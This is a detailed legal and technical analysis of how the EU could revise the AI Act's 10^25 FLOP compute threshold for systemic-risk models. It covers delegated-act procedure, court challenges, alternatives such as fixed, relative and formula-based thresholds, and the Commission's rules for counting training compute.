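Delegated acts under the Digital Services Act are subject to the same three-month scrutiny period, extendable by three months. A recent example is Delegated Regulation 2025/2050, which sets out how independent researchers can obtain data from very large online platforms. The Commission asked for evidence in April 2023, published a draft on 29 October 2024 and adopted the act on 1 July 2025, after more than two years of preparation. Scrutiny and publication took another 120 days, almost exactly as in the middle column above, and the act entered into force on 29 October 2025.

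Ordinary legislation can be faster than that. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended dozens of provisions of the AI Act, took 250 days from proposal to entry into force. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, according to agentliability-eu.pages.dev. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council decided on 29 June. The Official Journal published the law on 24 July as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and it entered into force on 27 July, according to Mondaq.

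Counting from the Commission's decision in each case, a delegated act without an extension is about four months faster than the Omnibus. With an extension it is 37 days faster, which is a surprisingly small gain for a power justified mainly by speed.

The Omnibus was an unusually quick law, however, because duties for many high-risk AI systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and postponing them after that date would have left companies unsure of their obligations. A compute threshold creates no such deadline. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. If the Commission proposed a law to change the threshold, Parliament and Council could amend the number, attach other demands or leave the proposal pending. A delegated act passes unless a large majority in one of them objects. Delegation mainly offers predictability, since the Commission knows on the day of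 adoption that the procedure will end within about seven months.

The preparation is harder to predict. A new compute figure would be much simpler than the rules on researchers' access, which had to set up procedures for vetting applicants and settling disputes. If the Commission already had the evidence, it could plausibly hold the expert meetings, collect public comments and translate the text in three or four months. The whole process would then take seven or eight months without an extension, but this is an estimate that can't be checked against a previous revision of the threshold because there is no record of one.

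### Models already on the market

Article 51 makes no exception for existing models and has no transitional rule for a new threshold. Suppose the Commission lowered the threshold to 3 × 10^24 FLOP when a company had already been selling a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP for a year. The presumption would cover that model from the day the delegated act entered into force. The company's two weeks to notify the Commission would start that day at the latest. They might start when the act was published in the Official Journal, since the company would then know that its model was going to meet the condition.

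The company could rebut the presumption more easily than one that had not started training, because it could submit test results and a year of experience with users. If the rebuttal failed, the extra duties would apply to a product that was designed without them in mind. Some measures would come too late for an open model, since nobody can secure weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

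The Commission could soften this by giving the act a later date of application. The legislators did something similar in 2024, when they gave providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the 2027 calendar, that grace period would help few models, because it would expire about a month after the act entered into force, or before entry into force if there were an extension. If the Commission lowered the threshold, a new transition period of several months would seem lawful and sensible, because companies chose their training budgets under the old threshold.

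Raising the threshold would remove models from the systemic-risk class, but not all of them automatically. If the threshold rose to 10^26, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but it would stay in the class if someone showed that it had them. Otherwise, the Commission would most naturally remove it from the public list, since its provider has no right to request a reassessment.

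Models that the Commission had designated individually would stay in the systemic-risk class at least until it reassessed them. Their providers could cite the new threshold when requesting a reassessment, but it would not necessarily decide the outcome, because compute is only one of the criteria for designation. The Commission could presumably still pursue breaches committed before the change. A provider might argue that EU law entitles it to the more lenient later rule, but it is unclear whether that principle extends to a change in who owes a duty.

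### Annulment

Any member state, Parliament or the Council can ask the EU courts to annul a delegated act, for instance because it changes an essential element of the law. The time limit is two months, plus some extra days under the courts' rules of procedure. For an act published on 10 June 2027, the deadline would fall in early September.

A company must also show that the act concerns it directly and needs no further implementing measures. If a lower threshold brought a provider's model into the class, the provider would have a good case, because the duty to notify would follow from the act itself. A company complaining that a higher threshold had taken its rivals' models out of the class would have a much weaker case. The cities that challenged the diesel limits failed at this stage.

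The courts give the Commission wide discretion on technical questions and intervene only for a manifest error of assessment, broadly a mistake serious enough to make the conclusion implausible. They can still examine the science closely, as they did in a dispute about titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint. In 2019 the Commission adopted a delegated act classifying certain powder forms of the pigment as a suspected carcinogen when inhaled. The Commission followed an opinion from the European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee, which had relied on a study of tumours in rats.

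Rats may develop tumours from any dust if they inhale more than their lungs can clear. The committee therefore had to work out how overloaded the lungs had been. It based its calculation on the density of single titanium dioxide particles. But the particles form clumps with gaps in them, so the same mass takes up more room in the lung than the committee had assumed. In November 2022, the General Court held in case T-279/20 and two related cases that the committee had not considered all the relevant factors, and that the Commission had made a manifest error by following its opinion. The court annulled the classification and added that the law covers only substances with an intrinsic property of causing cancer. France and the Commission appealed, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals on 1 August 2025.

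The equivalent mistake for the compute threshold would be to leave something relevant out of a calculation. Suppose the Commission justified a threshold of 10^26 by comparing the compute of leading models, but counted only their main training runs and omitted the compute used for synthetic data and fine-tuning, which also counts towards the threshold. A court could annul the act for that reason without deciding which number was right. It would be much less likely to intervene if the Commission had considered all the evidence and chosen 10^26 over 5 × 10^25.

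Litigation would be slow. The titanium dioxide case ended almost six years after the act was adopted. A General Court judgment annulling a regulation takes effect only once the time for an appeal has passed or the Court of Justice has dismissed the appeal, so the classification stayed in force throughout. An unlawful threshold could likewise apply to several generations of models before the 10^25 threshold was restored.

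### Failure to act

The courts can also rule that the Commission unlawfully failed to adopt a delegated act. The leading example is *Sweden v Commission* (case T-521/14). The EU's law on biocides, products such as disinfectants and insecticides, required the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 13 December 2013 with scientific criteria for identifying substances that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline, saying it first had to assess the economic and other effects of the possible criteria. Sweden sued, with the support of Parliament, the Council and several other member states. In December 2015 the General Court held that the Commission had a clear and unconditional duty, and that nothing in the law let it delay the criteria to carry out an impact assessment. The court could declare the failure but not write the criteria itself, and the Commission did not adopt them until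 September 2017, almost four years late.

Anyone suing over the compute threshold could not use Sweden's best argument, that the Commission had missed a deadline, because Article 51(3) sets no date and applies only "when necessary". According to Mondaq, the 2026 amending regulation requires the Commission to use a new power to adopt delegated acts on overlaps between the AI Act and product safety law by 2 August 2027. Article 51(3) still has no deadline.

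Before suing the Commission for failure to act, an applicant must call on it to act, and the Commission then has two months to define its position. If it replied that it had examined the threshold and found no change necessary, that would probably end the failure to act in the legal sense. The applicant would then have to challenge the reply instead and show that it contained a manifest error. A published opinion of the scientific panel that the 10^25 threshold no longer singles out the most advanced models would be useful evidence of such an error.

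## Raising, lowering or indexing the compute number

Whether 10^25 FLOP still reflects the state of the art depends on what "state of the art" means, and Article 51(3) allows two readings that call for opposite changes. If the systemic-risk category is meant for the most advanced models of the day, the threshold should rise as training runs grow. But if it is meant for models above a fixed level of dangerous capability, better methods let developers reach that level with less compute, so the threshold should fall.

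### Three years of growth under both readings

The negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. If the compute of the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year since then, the threshold would have to be 125 times higher by December 2026, at 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP, to keep its place relative to those runs. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, a developer could by then match a 2023 model trained with 10^25 FLOP using only about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 4.6 × 10^22 if the yearly cut is sixfold. A threshold that tracked the largest runs would then be about 3,400 times higher than one that tracked a fixed capability if the yearly cut is threefold, and 27,000 times higher if it is sixfold.

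The lower figures would barely distinguish the stricter class from general-purpose models as a whole. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, a model probably counts as general-purpose above 10^23 FLOP, so a threshold of 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP would put practically every general-purpose model under the presumption. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP by May 2025.

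The definition of high-impact capabilities favours the first reading, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones and specifies no fixed ability. But the second reading reflects a real concern, since a model that could help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when a stronger model appears. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes adjusting a compute threshold when a model reaches a given performance with less compute than its predecessors. That threshold is meant for pausing AI development, for which a fixed level of danger is the natural measure.

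Changing the compute threshold cannot close a gap in the AI Act's coverage of small models. Even designation by the Commission requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A small model with abilities that were at the frontier in 2023 may therefore fall outside the systemic-risk class, unless its impact is large enough. If the Commission lowered the threshold to catch such models, their providers could correctly argue under Article 3(64) that the models no longer match the most advanced ones.

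### How reliable the growth rates are

The growth rate of training compute is better established. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same figure. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval is four- to sixfold, so the raised threshold for December 2026 would be between 6.4 × 10^26 and 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

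However, a trend fitted to data since 2020 responds slowly to recent changes. The largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, took an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. In July 2026 the largest known training run was still that of xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The record therefore rose tenfold in 31 months, or about 2.4-fold a year. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so someone may have trained a larger model without outsiders knowing.

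Estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary far more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a rate of about threefold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report* gives a range of two- to sixfold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give a central estimate of sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which combines results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability.

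Their method shows where the uncertainty comes from. They assume that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as C = k ln F + b, where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the training methods. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

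But k is based on three families of four models each. One family alone implies a fourfold yearly gain and another a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Over three years, that range would put the lowered threshold anywhere between 10^25 and 8 × 10^19 FLOP, so the Commission could cite this evidence for almost any number it picked.

Algorithmic efficiency may not improve at a single yearly rate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most innovations gave modest savings that did not depend on the size of the training run. The exception was the move from LSTMs, older networks that process text one token at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the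 transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By extrapolation, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could account for, on a logarithmic scale, to this switch and to a better balance between model size and data.

If that is right, a rate measured on very large runs overstates the gains from better methods on small ones. A threshold lowered at that rate would catch many models weaker than the 2023 frontier. The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, though, so the finding is a reason for caution about lowering the threshold by formula, but it can't be used to derive a better formula.

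More efficient hardware, the other development that Article 51(3) mentions, makes a training run faster or cheaper but does not change the number of operations in it, which depends on the model, the data and the training method. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the chips for a 10^25 run would cost about 30% as much after three years. Developers have made their runs larger and spent more on them. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, which, multiplied by the 1.49-fold annual gain in performance per dollar, gives roughly the fivefold annual growth in compute.

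A threshold set in money would have automatically corresponded to more operations each year as hardware became more efficient. California's legislature passed a bill with a threshold of $100 million in training costs, but the governor vetoed it, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The threshold in Article 51(2) is a number of operations, so the Commission has to adjust it for hardware efficiency itself.

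### How far below the frontier the threshold should be

Even under the first reading, the threshold should be below the compute of the largest training run, since another developer can match the best model with less compute. Ho and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the margin. If two developers use the same methods and one has a tenth of the other's compute, its model should score lower by 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39. The best score rises by about 0.55 a year, so the smaller model would be about eight months behind. The lag is six months with the lowest value of k and ten months with the highest. A threshold at a tenth of the largest run would thus cover models less than a year behind the frontier, plus a few from developers with worse methods.

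It would still miss developers whose methods are much better. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 2.47 on the same scale, almost the same as Grok 4's 2.51, yet Epoch AI thinks it probably took less than 10^25 FLOP, under a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and scored only 1.60. The current threshold therefore covers GPT-4 and probably misses o4-mini. The scores somewhat overstate o4-mini's relative ability because the benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and its compute depends on how one counts help from larger models. But no compute threshold could include o4-mini without also including GPT-4 and a great many weaker models.

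### The updating framework in the Commission's external study

Erben and colleagues adopt the first reading. They think the threshold should identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they advise against using compute to track a fixed level of capability. They therefore recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

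They identify three pressures on the number. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Society's adaptation is a reason to raise it, for example when people have built defences against a capability that was once dangerous. Limited staff at the regulator is another reason to raise it, since each assessment takes time and expertise. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began. However, a staff shortage is unrelated to the state of the art, so it could not justify a higher threshold under Article 51(3). Adaptation is also a doubtful ground, because it changes how much harm a model can do, not how its capabilities compare with those of other models.

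The study then describes how a regulator would set the number:

- It decides how many models it wants to cover, based on how many developers are at the frontier and how many models its staff can assess.
- It projects the growth of training runs to the end of the review period. With reviews every six months, it would set the threshold to allow for a doubling.
- It checks the results against assessments of the covered models. If these consistently show little risk, the threshold is probably too low.
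- It publishes projected ranges for future thresholds, without being bound by them, because training takes two to six months and developers need to plan.

When a capability spreads to smaller models, the study recommends that regulators lower the threshold only as a last resort, after trying other tools. If efficiency improved faster than compute grew, a lower threshold might also need a cut-off date to exclude models developed earlier. Direct evidence on efficiency at the frontier is extremely expensive to produce, and the study raises the question of whether the authorities could pay for their own experiments.

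Its advice on timing is less settled. The summary recommends reviews twice a year, while the main chapter tentatively favours continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which could react faster but would make planning harder for developers. Either approach could work for gathering evidence, but the Commission could not produce a new number every six months, because even a delegated act that meets no obstacles takes seven or eight months including preparation. At fivefold yearly growth, frontier compute almost triples in eight months, so the Commission would have to base the number on a forecast of where the frontier will be when the act enters into force.

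### How many models each threshold would capture

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of models above fixed compute thresholds and the number close to the largest training run. They first projected the world's total AI compute, with a central growth rate of 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives the median results of 1,000 simulations with varying assumptions, with 90% intervals in brackets.

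| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP, total by year's end | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The counts for the fixed and relative thresholds differ partly because the first three rows are cumulative, while the last counts only new models. But the number of new models each year also differs. On the median figures, about 22 models cross 10^25 in 2025 and about 48 in 2028, while the relative threshold captures about 15 every year.

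Kumar and Manning tested their forecasting model against the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within its intervals. This is weak evidence because they had fitted the model to data from the same years. Later counts are a better test, and so far they agree with the forecast for AI models above 10^25 FLOP. The median forecast was 45 such models by the end of 2025. By the middle of that year, Epoch AI had identified 33 and could not rule out another 22.

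Epoch AI forecast in May 2025 that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. Both forecasts draw on the same Epoch database, so they could share its errors. The database omits many less prominent models, so the counts are more likely to be too low, particularly for thresholds far below the frontier. For the same date, Epoch's cautious scenario gives about 10 models and its aggressive scenario about 80. Erben and colleagues forecast the number above 10^25 at three dates up to August 2026, and their range was even wider, from 25 to 2,007. It is safe to predict that the numbers will grow, but the forecasts are too imprecise for choosing a threshold that will capture an exact number of models, such as 15.

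### Six models under the alternatives

The Commission could respond to this growth in several ways. The table below applies four of them to six models as of December 2026, using Epoch AI's compute estimates. The column for a tenth of the largest run takes Grok 4's as the largest, and the column for fivefold growth starts from 10^25 in December 2023. If the threshold stayed at 10^25, the presumption would cover all six models.

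| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Fixed at 10^26 | A tenth of the largest run (5 × 10^25) | Fivefold yearly growth (1.25 × 10^27) | Notification at 10^25, full duties at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Out | Out | Out | Notification |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Out | Out | Out | Notification |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Out | In | Out | Notification |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | In | In | Out | Full duties |
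| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | In | In | Out | Full duties |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | In | In | Out | Full duties |

The figures for Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3 are fairly precise, because outsiders know a good deal about how Meta and xAI trained them. Epoch AI calls its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative and thinks the true value probably lies between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the model could fall on either side of a 10^26 threshold. When Epoch has to infer compute from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The AI Office would have better data, since providers must substantiate their notifications.

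### A new fixed number

A fixed threshold of 10^26 needs only one decision, and developers can plan around it until the next decision. It would free Meta and OpenAI from the presumption for models that are no longer near the frontier. But its effect would last only about two years on Kumar and Manning's forecast, in which about as many models exceed 10^26 at the end of 2028 as exceed 10^25 at the end of 2026. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the threshold would have had to reach 10^26 by about May 2025 to keep its original position relative to the frontier.

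A more serious risk is that the best models might not be the largest. The news outlet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, but was not markedly better in assessments than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. If several of the most advanced models used less than 10^26 FLOP, a delegated act that raised the threshold to that level would be open to challenge.

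This is one form of a general objection by Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her objection applies more to a threshold that stays fixed for years than to one that the Commission reviews often and supplements by designating individual models, although designation would have to cover the efficient models that fall below it.

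### A fraction of the largest known run

A relative threshold is set at a fraction of the compute used in the largest training run, so it follows the frontier without anyone having to forecast it. In Kumar and Manning's version, the regulator records the largest run at the start of each quarter. The rules then apply to every model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth of that run's compute.

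If the Commission instead applied the current threshold to all models on the market, one company's launch could immediately change another's duties. When xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, a threshold set at one tenth of the record training compute would have risen to 4.6 × 10^25 floating-point operations. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B would have left the systemic-risk class that day, although neither model had changed. But the record can only rise, so a model planned below the threshold would not later exceed it unless the regulator corrected an overestimate of the record.

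The scheme also relies on the leader using good methods. If a company used 10^28 FLOP to train a poor model, the threshold would rise to 10^27, and all six models in the table would drop out even though they were as capable as before and perhaps, in some cases, still among the best. Erben and colleagues add that leading developers might time their disclosures to move the threshold. Confidentiality is also a problem, because anyone who knew the threshold and the fraction could work out how much compute the leader had used. The Commission could reduce all three problems by using the average of the five largest runs, but the threshold would then react more slowly when one company pulls far ahead.

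### A formula

With a formula, the threshold at time t is T(t) = T0 × g^(t − t0), where T0 is the starting value, t0 the starting date and g the yearly growth factor. This is the most predictable way to keep updating the threshold, because a company can calculate today what the threshold will be when it plans to start training, and no competitor can influence it.

Choosing g is difficult. With a factor of five, the threshold would have passed Grok 4's training compute in about May 2026, and by December none of the six models would be in the class. A factor of four gives a December threshold of 6.4 × 10^26, which also excludes all six. A factor of three gives 2.7 × 10^26, which still includes both Grok models. The lower bound of Epoch AI's confidence interval for the growth of training compute is four, so even a cautious estimate of the historical trend would have produced a threshold above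 every model in the table.

Compute growth could slow further after 2027 if training runs stop getting longer, since Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer runs. Developers might make up for this by using more chips. Because nobody can know this in advance, a formula should have a ceiling, for instance a fifth of the largest known run, and should expire after a year or two.

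The Commission would also have to choose which date determines the threshold for a given model. If the threshold grows fivefold a year, it rises by about 14% a month, so a company whose model was 10% above it could escape the duties by waiting a few weeks. Applying the threshold in force on the day a model's training starts would prevent this.

It is unclear whether Article 51(3) allows a formula. The Commission could argue that a threshold that moves with the frontier reflects the state of the art better than a fixed one. But Parliament and the Council could object only once, to the formula, and later values would apply automatically. A court might see that as weakening the control that Article 290 gives them. The Commission would be safer announcing the formula as a policy and adopting a delegated act for each new value, but each change would then take months.

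### A low number for notification and a high one for full duties

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), drawing on earlier work by Heim and Koessler, describes a trade-off in choosing a single threshold. A threshold above the frontier catches only models with new capabilities that are hard to predict. One at the frontier may already include dangerous models, and one below it is the most cautious but may burden companies needlessly. With two thresholds, providers would report any model above the lower one, and the full duties would apply only to models above the higher one. This eases the trade-off because reporting a model is much less of a burden than meeting the full duties.

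If notification began at 10^25 and the full duties at 10^26, Kumar and Manning's median estimates for the end of 2026 imply that 77 models would be notified and 24 of those would be subject to the full duties. The AI Office would have advance notice of efficient models and could designate any it considered concerning. Developers would know both thresholds in advance, but both would become outdated as training runs grew, and a very efficient model could still fall below the lower one.

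The Commission cannot use a delegated act under Article 51(3) to separate the duty to notify from the full duties, because the AI Act applies both to the same class of models. That would take a new law. As a partial substitute, the AI Office can already ask any provider of a general-purpose model for its technical documentation, which includes training compute. But the AI Office would have to know whom to ask, and providers of openly licensed models below the systemic-risk threshold are generally exempt from supplying this documentation.

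### The same number with an easier rebuttal

The Commission could also leave the threshold at 10^25 and publish guidelines on when it will accept a rebuttal. For example, it might normally accept one for a model whose test results are more than a year behind the frontier. This needs no delegated act and no forecast of compute growth. The Commission would also still learn of every training run above 10^25, so this option is the least likely to miss a dangerous model above that threshold.

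It would create a lot of work, though. All 77 providers' models in Kumar and Manning's median forecast for 2026 would start under the presumption, and the AI Office would have to examine each rebuttal without a statutory deadline. Companies would find it hard to predict outcomes, especially before training, when they have no model to test. Erben and colleagues suggest that a provider could then compare its planned model's design and function with those of existing models. This comparison is reasonable evidence for a conventional model but poor evidence for a novel one.

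The Act's wording also limits this approach, since it allows a rebuttal only "exceptionally" and only on the basis of a model's specific characteristics. If most models above the threshold were old or mediocre, the Commission would be granting the exception to most of them, and many providers would be relying more on other companies' progress than on anything specific to their own models. An easier rebuttal can handle a few wrongly classified models while the Commission prepares a new threshold, but it would be a poor permanent substitute for one.

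### The Digital Services Act as a working index

The Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users is an example of a legally sound index. It is tied to one tenth of the Union's population, and the Commission must adjust it only if the population changes by at least 5%, or more than 22 million people, from its 2020 level of about 447 million. The population has changed by far less since then.

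Indexing the platform threshold to population works because public statisticians measure the population, no platform can influence it, and it changes slowly. The legislators also chose the proportion, so the Commission only has to calculate the resulting figure. A platform that falls below that figure stays in the class until it has been below it for a full year, which prevents small fluctuations from switching its duties on and off.

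Training compute has none of these advantages. Companies control the figures and often keep them secret, and at fivefold yearly growth the largest training runs grow by 5% every 11 days. A platform's share of the population also directly measures its reach, which is the Digital Services Act's concern, whereas compute is only a proxy for capability. An index that tracked the largest training runs perfectly could still miss a model that reached the same capability with less compute.

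Parts of the design could still be used under the AI Act. The Commission could announce that it will propose raising the threshold tenfold whenever the average compute of the five largest known training runs has grown tenfold, provided that the models that would fall below the new threshold are no longer among the most advanced. If compute grows fivefold a year, this would happen about every 17 months, which leaves enough time to adopt a delegated act between increases. A provider whose model fell below the new threshold could keep its duties for a year if the model was still widely used, but the Commission could require this only by designating the model.

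*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends requiring regular updates to thresholds. Article 51(3) contains no such requirement, so the Commission could abandon any schedule it announced if it gave good reasons. Only Parliament and the Council could make the schedule a duty like the one in the Digital Services Act.

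## Changing how training compute is counted

Which models exceed 10^25 FLOP depends on which operations count toward the total, so the Commission could move models into or out of the systemic-risk class by changing the counting rules without changing the threshold. According to Erben and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to work out each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning step would miss more than 99% of the computation. Developers of language models have begun to use similar methods, training a model on material that it generates itself.

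A model's total training compute includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as pre-training (the large first training run). The detailed rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission does not seem to have revised the guidelines, as their download page still had only the text of 18 July 2025 on 1 May 2026.

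### Two ways to estimate the total

Providers may use any method that they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, provided they document their assumptions. The guidelines describe two methods. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U the average share of that peak the chips achieved.

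The second method starts from the model's architecture. For a large dense transformer, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, the approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

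Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the second formula gives 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues report a more detailed calculation that includes the extra computation long texts require and gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP.

The hardware method starts with Meta's 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second according to the guidelines. If the chips had run for 70 days at 40% of their peak, the total would be 3.9 × 10^25 operations, almost the same as with the other method. But the 70 days and the 40% are assumptions chosen for illustration. Utilisation, the share of peak speed achieved, is typically between 20% and 60% in language-model training, which over 70 days would give totals between 2.0 × 10^25 and 5.9 × 10^25. Outsiders often have to guess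 the utilisation, although the developer knows it.

One of the guidelines' examples shows how misleading a guess can be. Model H, an unnamed language model with a billion parameters, was trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission estimates that this took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The architecture formula would give the same result only if the model had been trained on about 110 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model in the annex. Either the chips ran at much less than half their peak performance, or they spent much of their time on work that the formula leaves out.

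Such a large gap is unusual. Across 23 models for which both estimates could be calculated, the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That still matters near the threshold, where one method could give 1.2 × 10^25 and the other 8.6 × 10^24 for the same model. Erben and colleagues wanted providers to report both figures and the regulator to use their geometric mean, which in this example would be just above 10^25. The Commission instead let providers choose the method, so a company with a model near the threshold can pick the one that keeps it below, as long as the company honestly believes the result.

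For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the architecture formula should count only the active parameters, because the idle ones perform no operations. A model with 600 billion parameters might use 40 billion at a time. With 15 trillion training tokens, the active parameters give 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold, while counting all the parameters would give 5.4 × 10^25.

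### What counts towards the total

Under the guidelines' general rule, providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The table compares the guidelines' more specific rules with the advice of Erben and colleagues, whose default was to count any compute that directly updates the final model's parameters.

| Activity | Guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
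| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other later training | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including samples the developer discards | Counts only if the data depend on the current state of the model in training |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Left out | Left out if other developers could reuse the data |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Left out | Left out |
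| Testing, including red-teaming | Left out | Left out, since it does not update the model |
| Models merged into one | The compute behind all the combined weights counts | A shared base model counts once, plus the separate training of each version |
| Training a larger model whose knowledge passes to this one | Left out | Left out |
| Training reward models, which score the main model's answers | Left out | Usually left out, unless the two models train each other |

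The largest disagreement is over whether to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data. Erben and colleagues compare generating it to preparing any other dataset, which a developer can store and use for several models. They add that a company that makes its own synthetic data would have a higher count than one that buys it. These objections are reasonable, but Recital 111 expressly lists synthetic data generation, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because nobody can reliably tell it apart from other text on the internet.

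Merging models can produce even larger differences. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each and joins them into a mixture-of-experts model. Under the guidelines, the compute used to train existing weights counts toward the new model's total, which would be 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the compute of the largest of the ten, which would leave the combined model below the threshold. They argue that combining models seldom creates new abilities, but concede that developers could hide compute this way.

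All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. This is sensible for the common formats, because models trained with the same number of operations have nearly the same capabilities whether each number uses 32 bits or 16. It is less clear how to treat designs such as BitNet, which replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16 for such models, which would reduce a count of 2 × 10^25 FLOP to about 5 × 10^23. However, they derive that factor from energy savings, while the threshold in Article 51(2) is set in operations.

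### How reinforcement learning can carry a model over the threshold

A hypothetical company trains a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempted solutions to problems, a program scores them, and further training makes the model more likely to produce solutions like the high-scoring ones. The model generates 3 trillion tokens of solutions, and the company trains it on the best 600 billion. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six.

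| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 2 × 10^11 × 7 × 10^12 | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| Writing the solutions it keeps | 2 × 2 × 10^11 × 6 × 10^11 | 0.24 × 10^24 |
| Writing the solutions it discards | 2 × 2 × 10^11 × 2.4 × 10^12 | 0.96 × 10^24 |
| Training on the solutions it keeps | 6 × 2 × 10^11 × 6 × 10^11 | 0.72 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 1.03 × 10^25 |

The total exceeds the 10^25 threshold only because it includes the discarded solutions. Without them, it is 9.4 × 10^24. The guidelines require the company to count them because it had to generate them to find the good ones.

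Reinforcement learning accounts for 19% of this total, close to the roughly 20% of compute that DeepSeek used for the later training of its reasoning model R1. Erben and colleagues proposed that providers need not track activities that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. This would have let the company leave out the whole reinforcement-learning stage and stay below the threshold. The Commission did not adopt such a cut-off, and the example suggests that it was right not to, especially as the share of compute used for later training is rising.

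### When a provider must estimate, and who counts as one

Providers should estimate total compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, their notification must give the figure to two significant digits and explain how they reached it. Otherwise, they must keep monitoring the model's actual and expected compute. If the company in the example had planned to discard fewer solutions and expected a total of 9.5 × 10^24, it would have had to notify the Commission once it knew that the model would cross the threshold.

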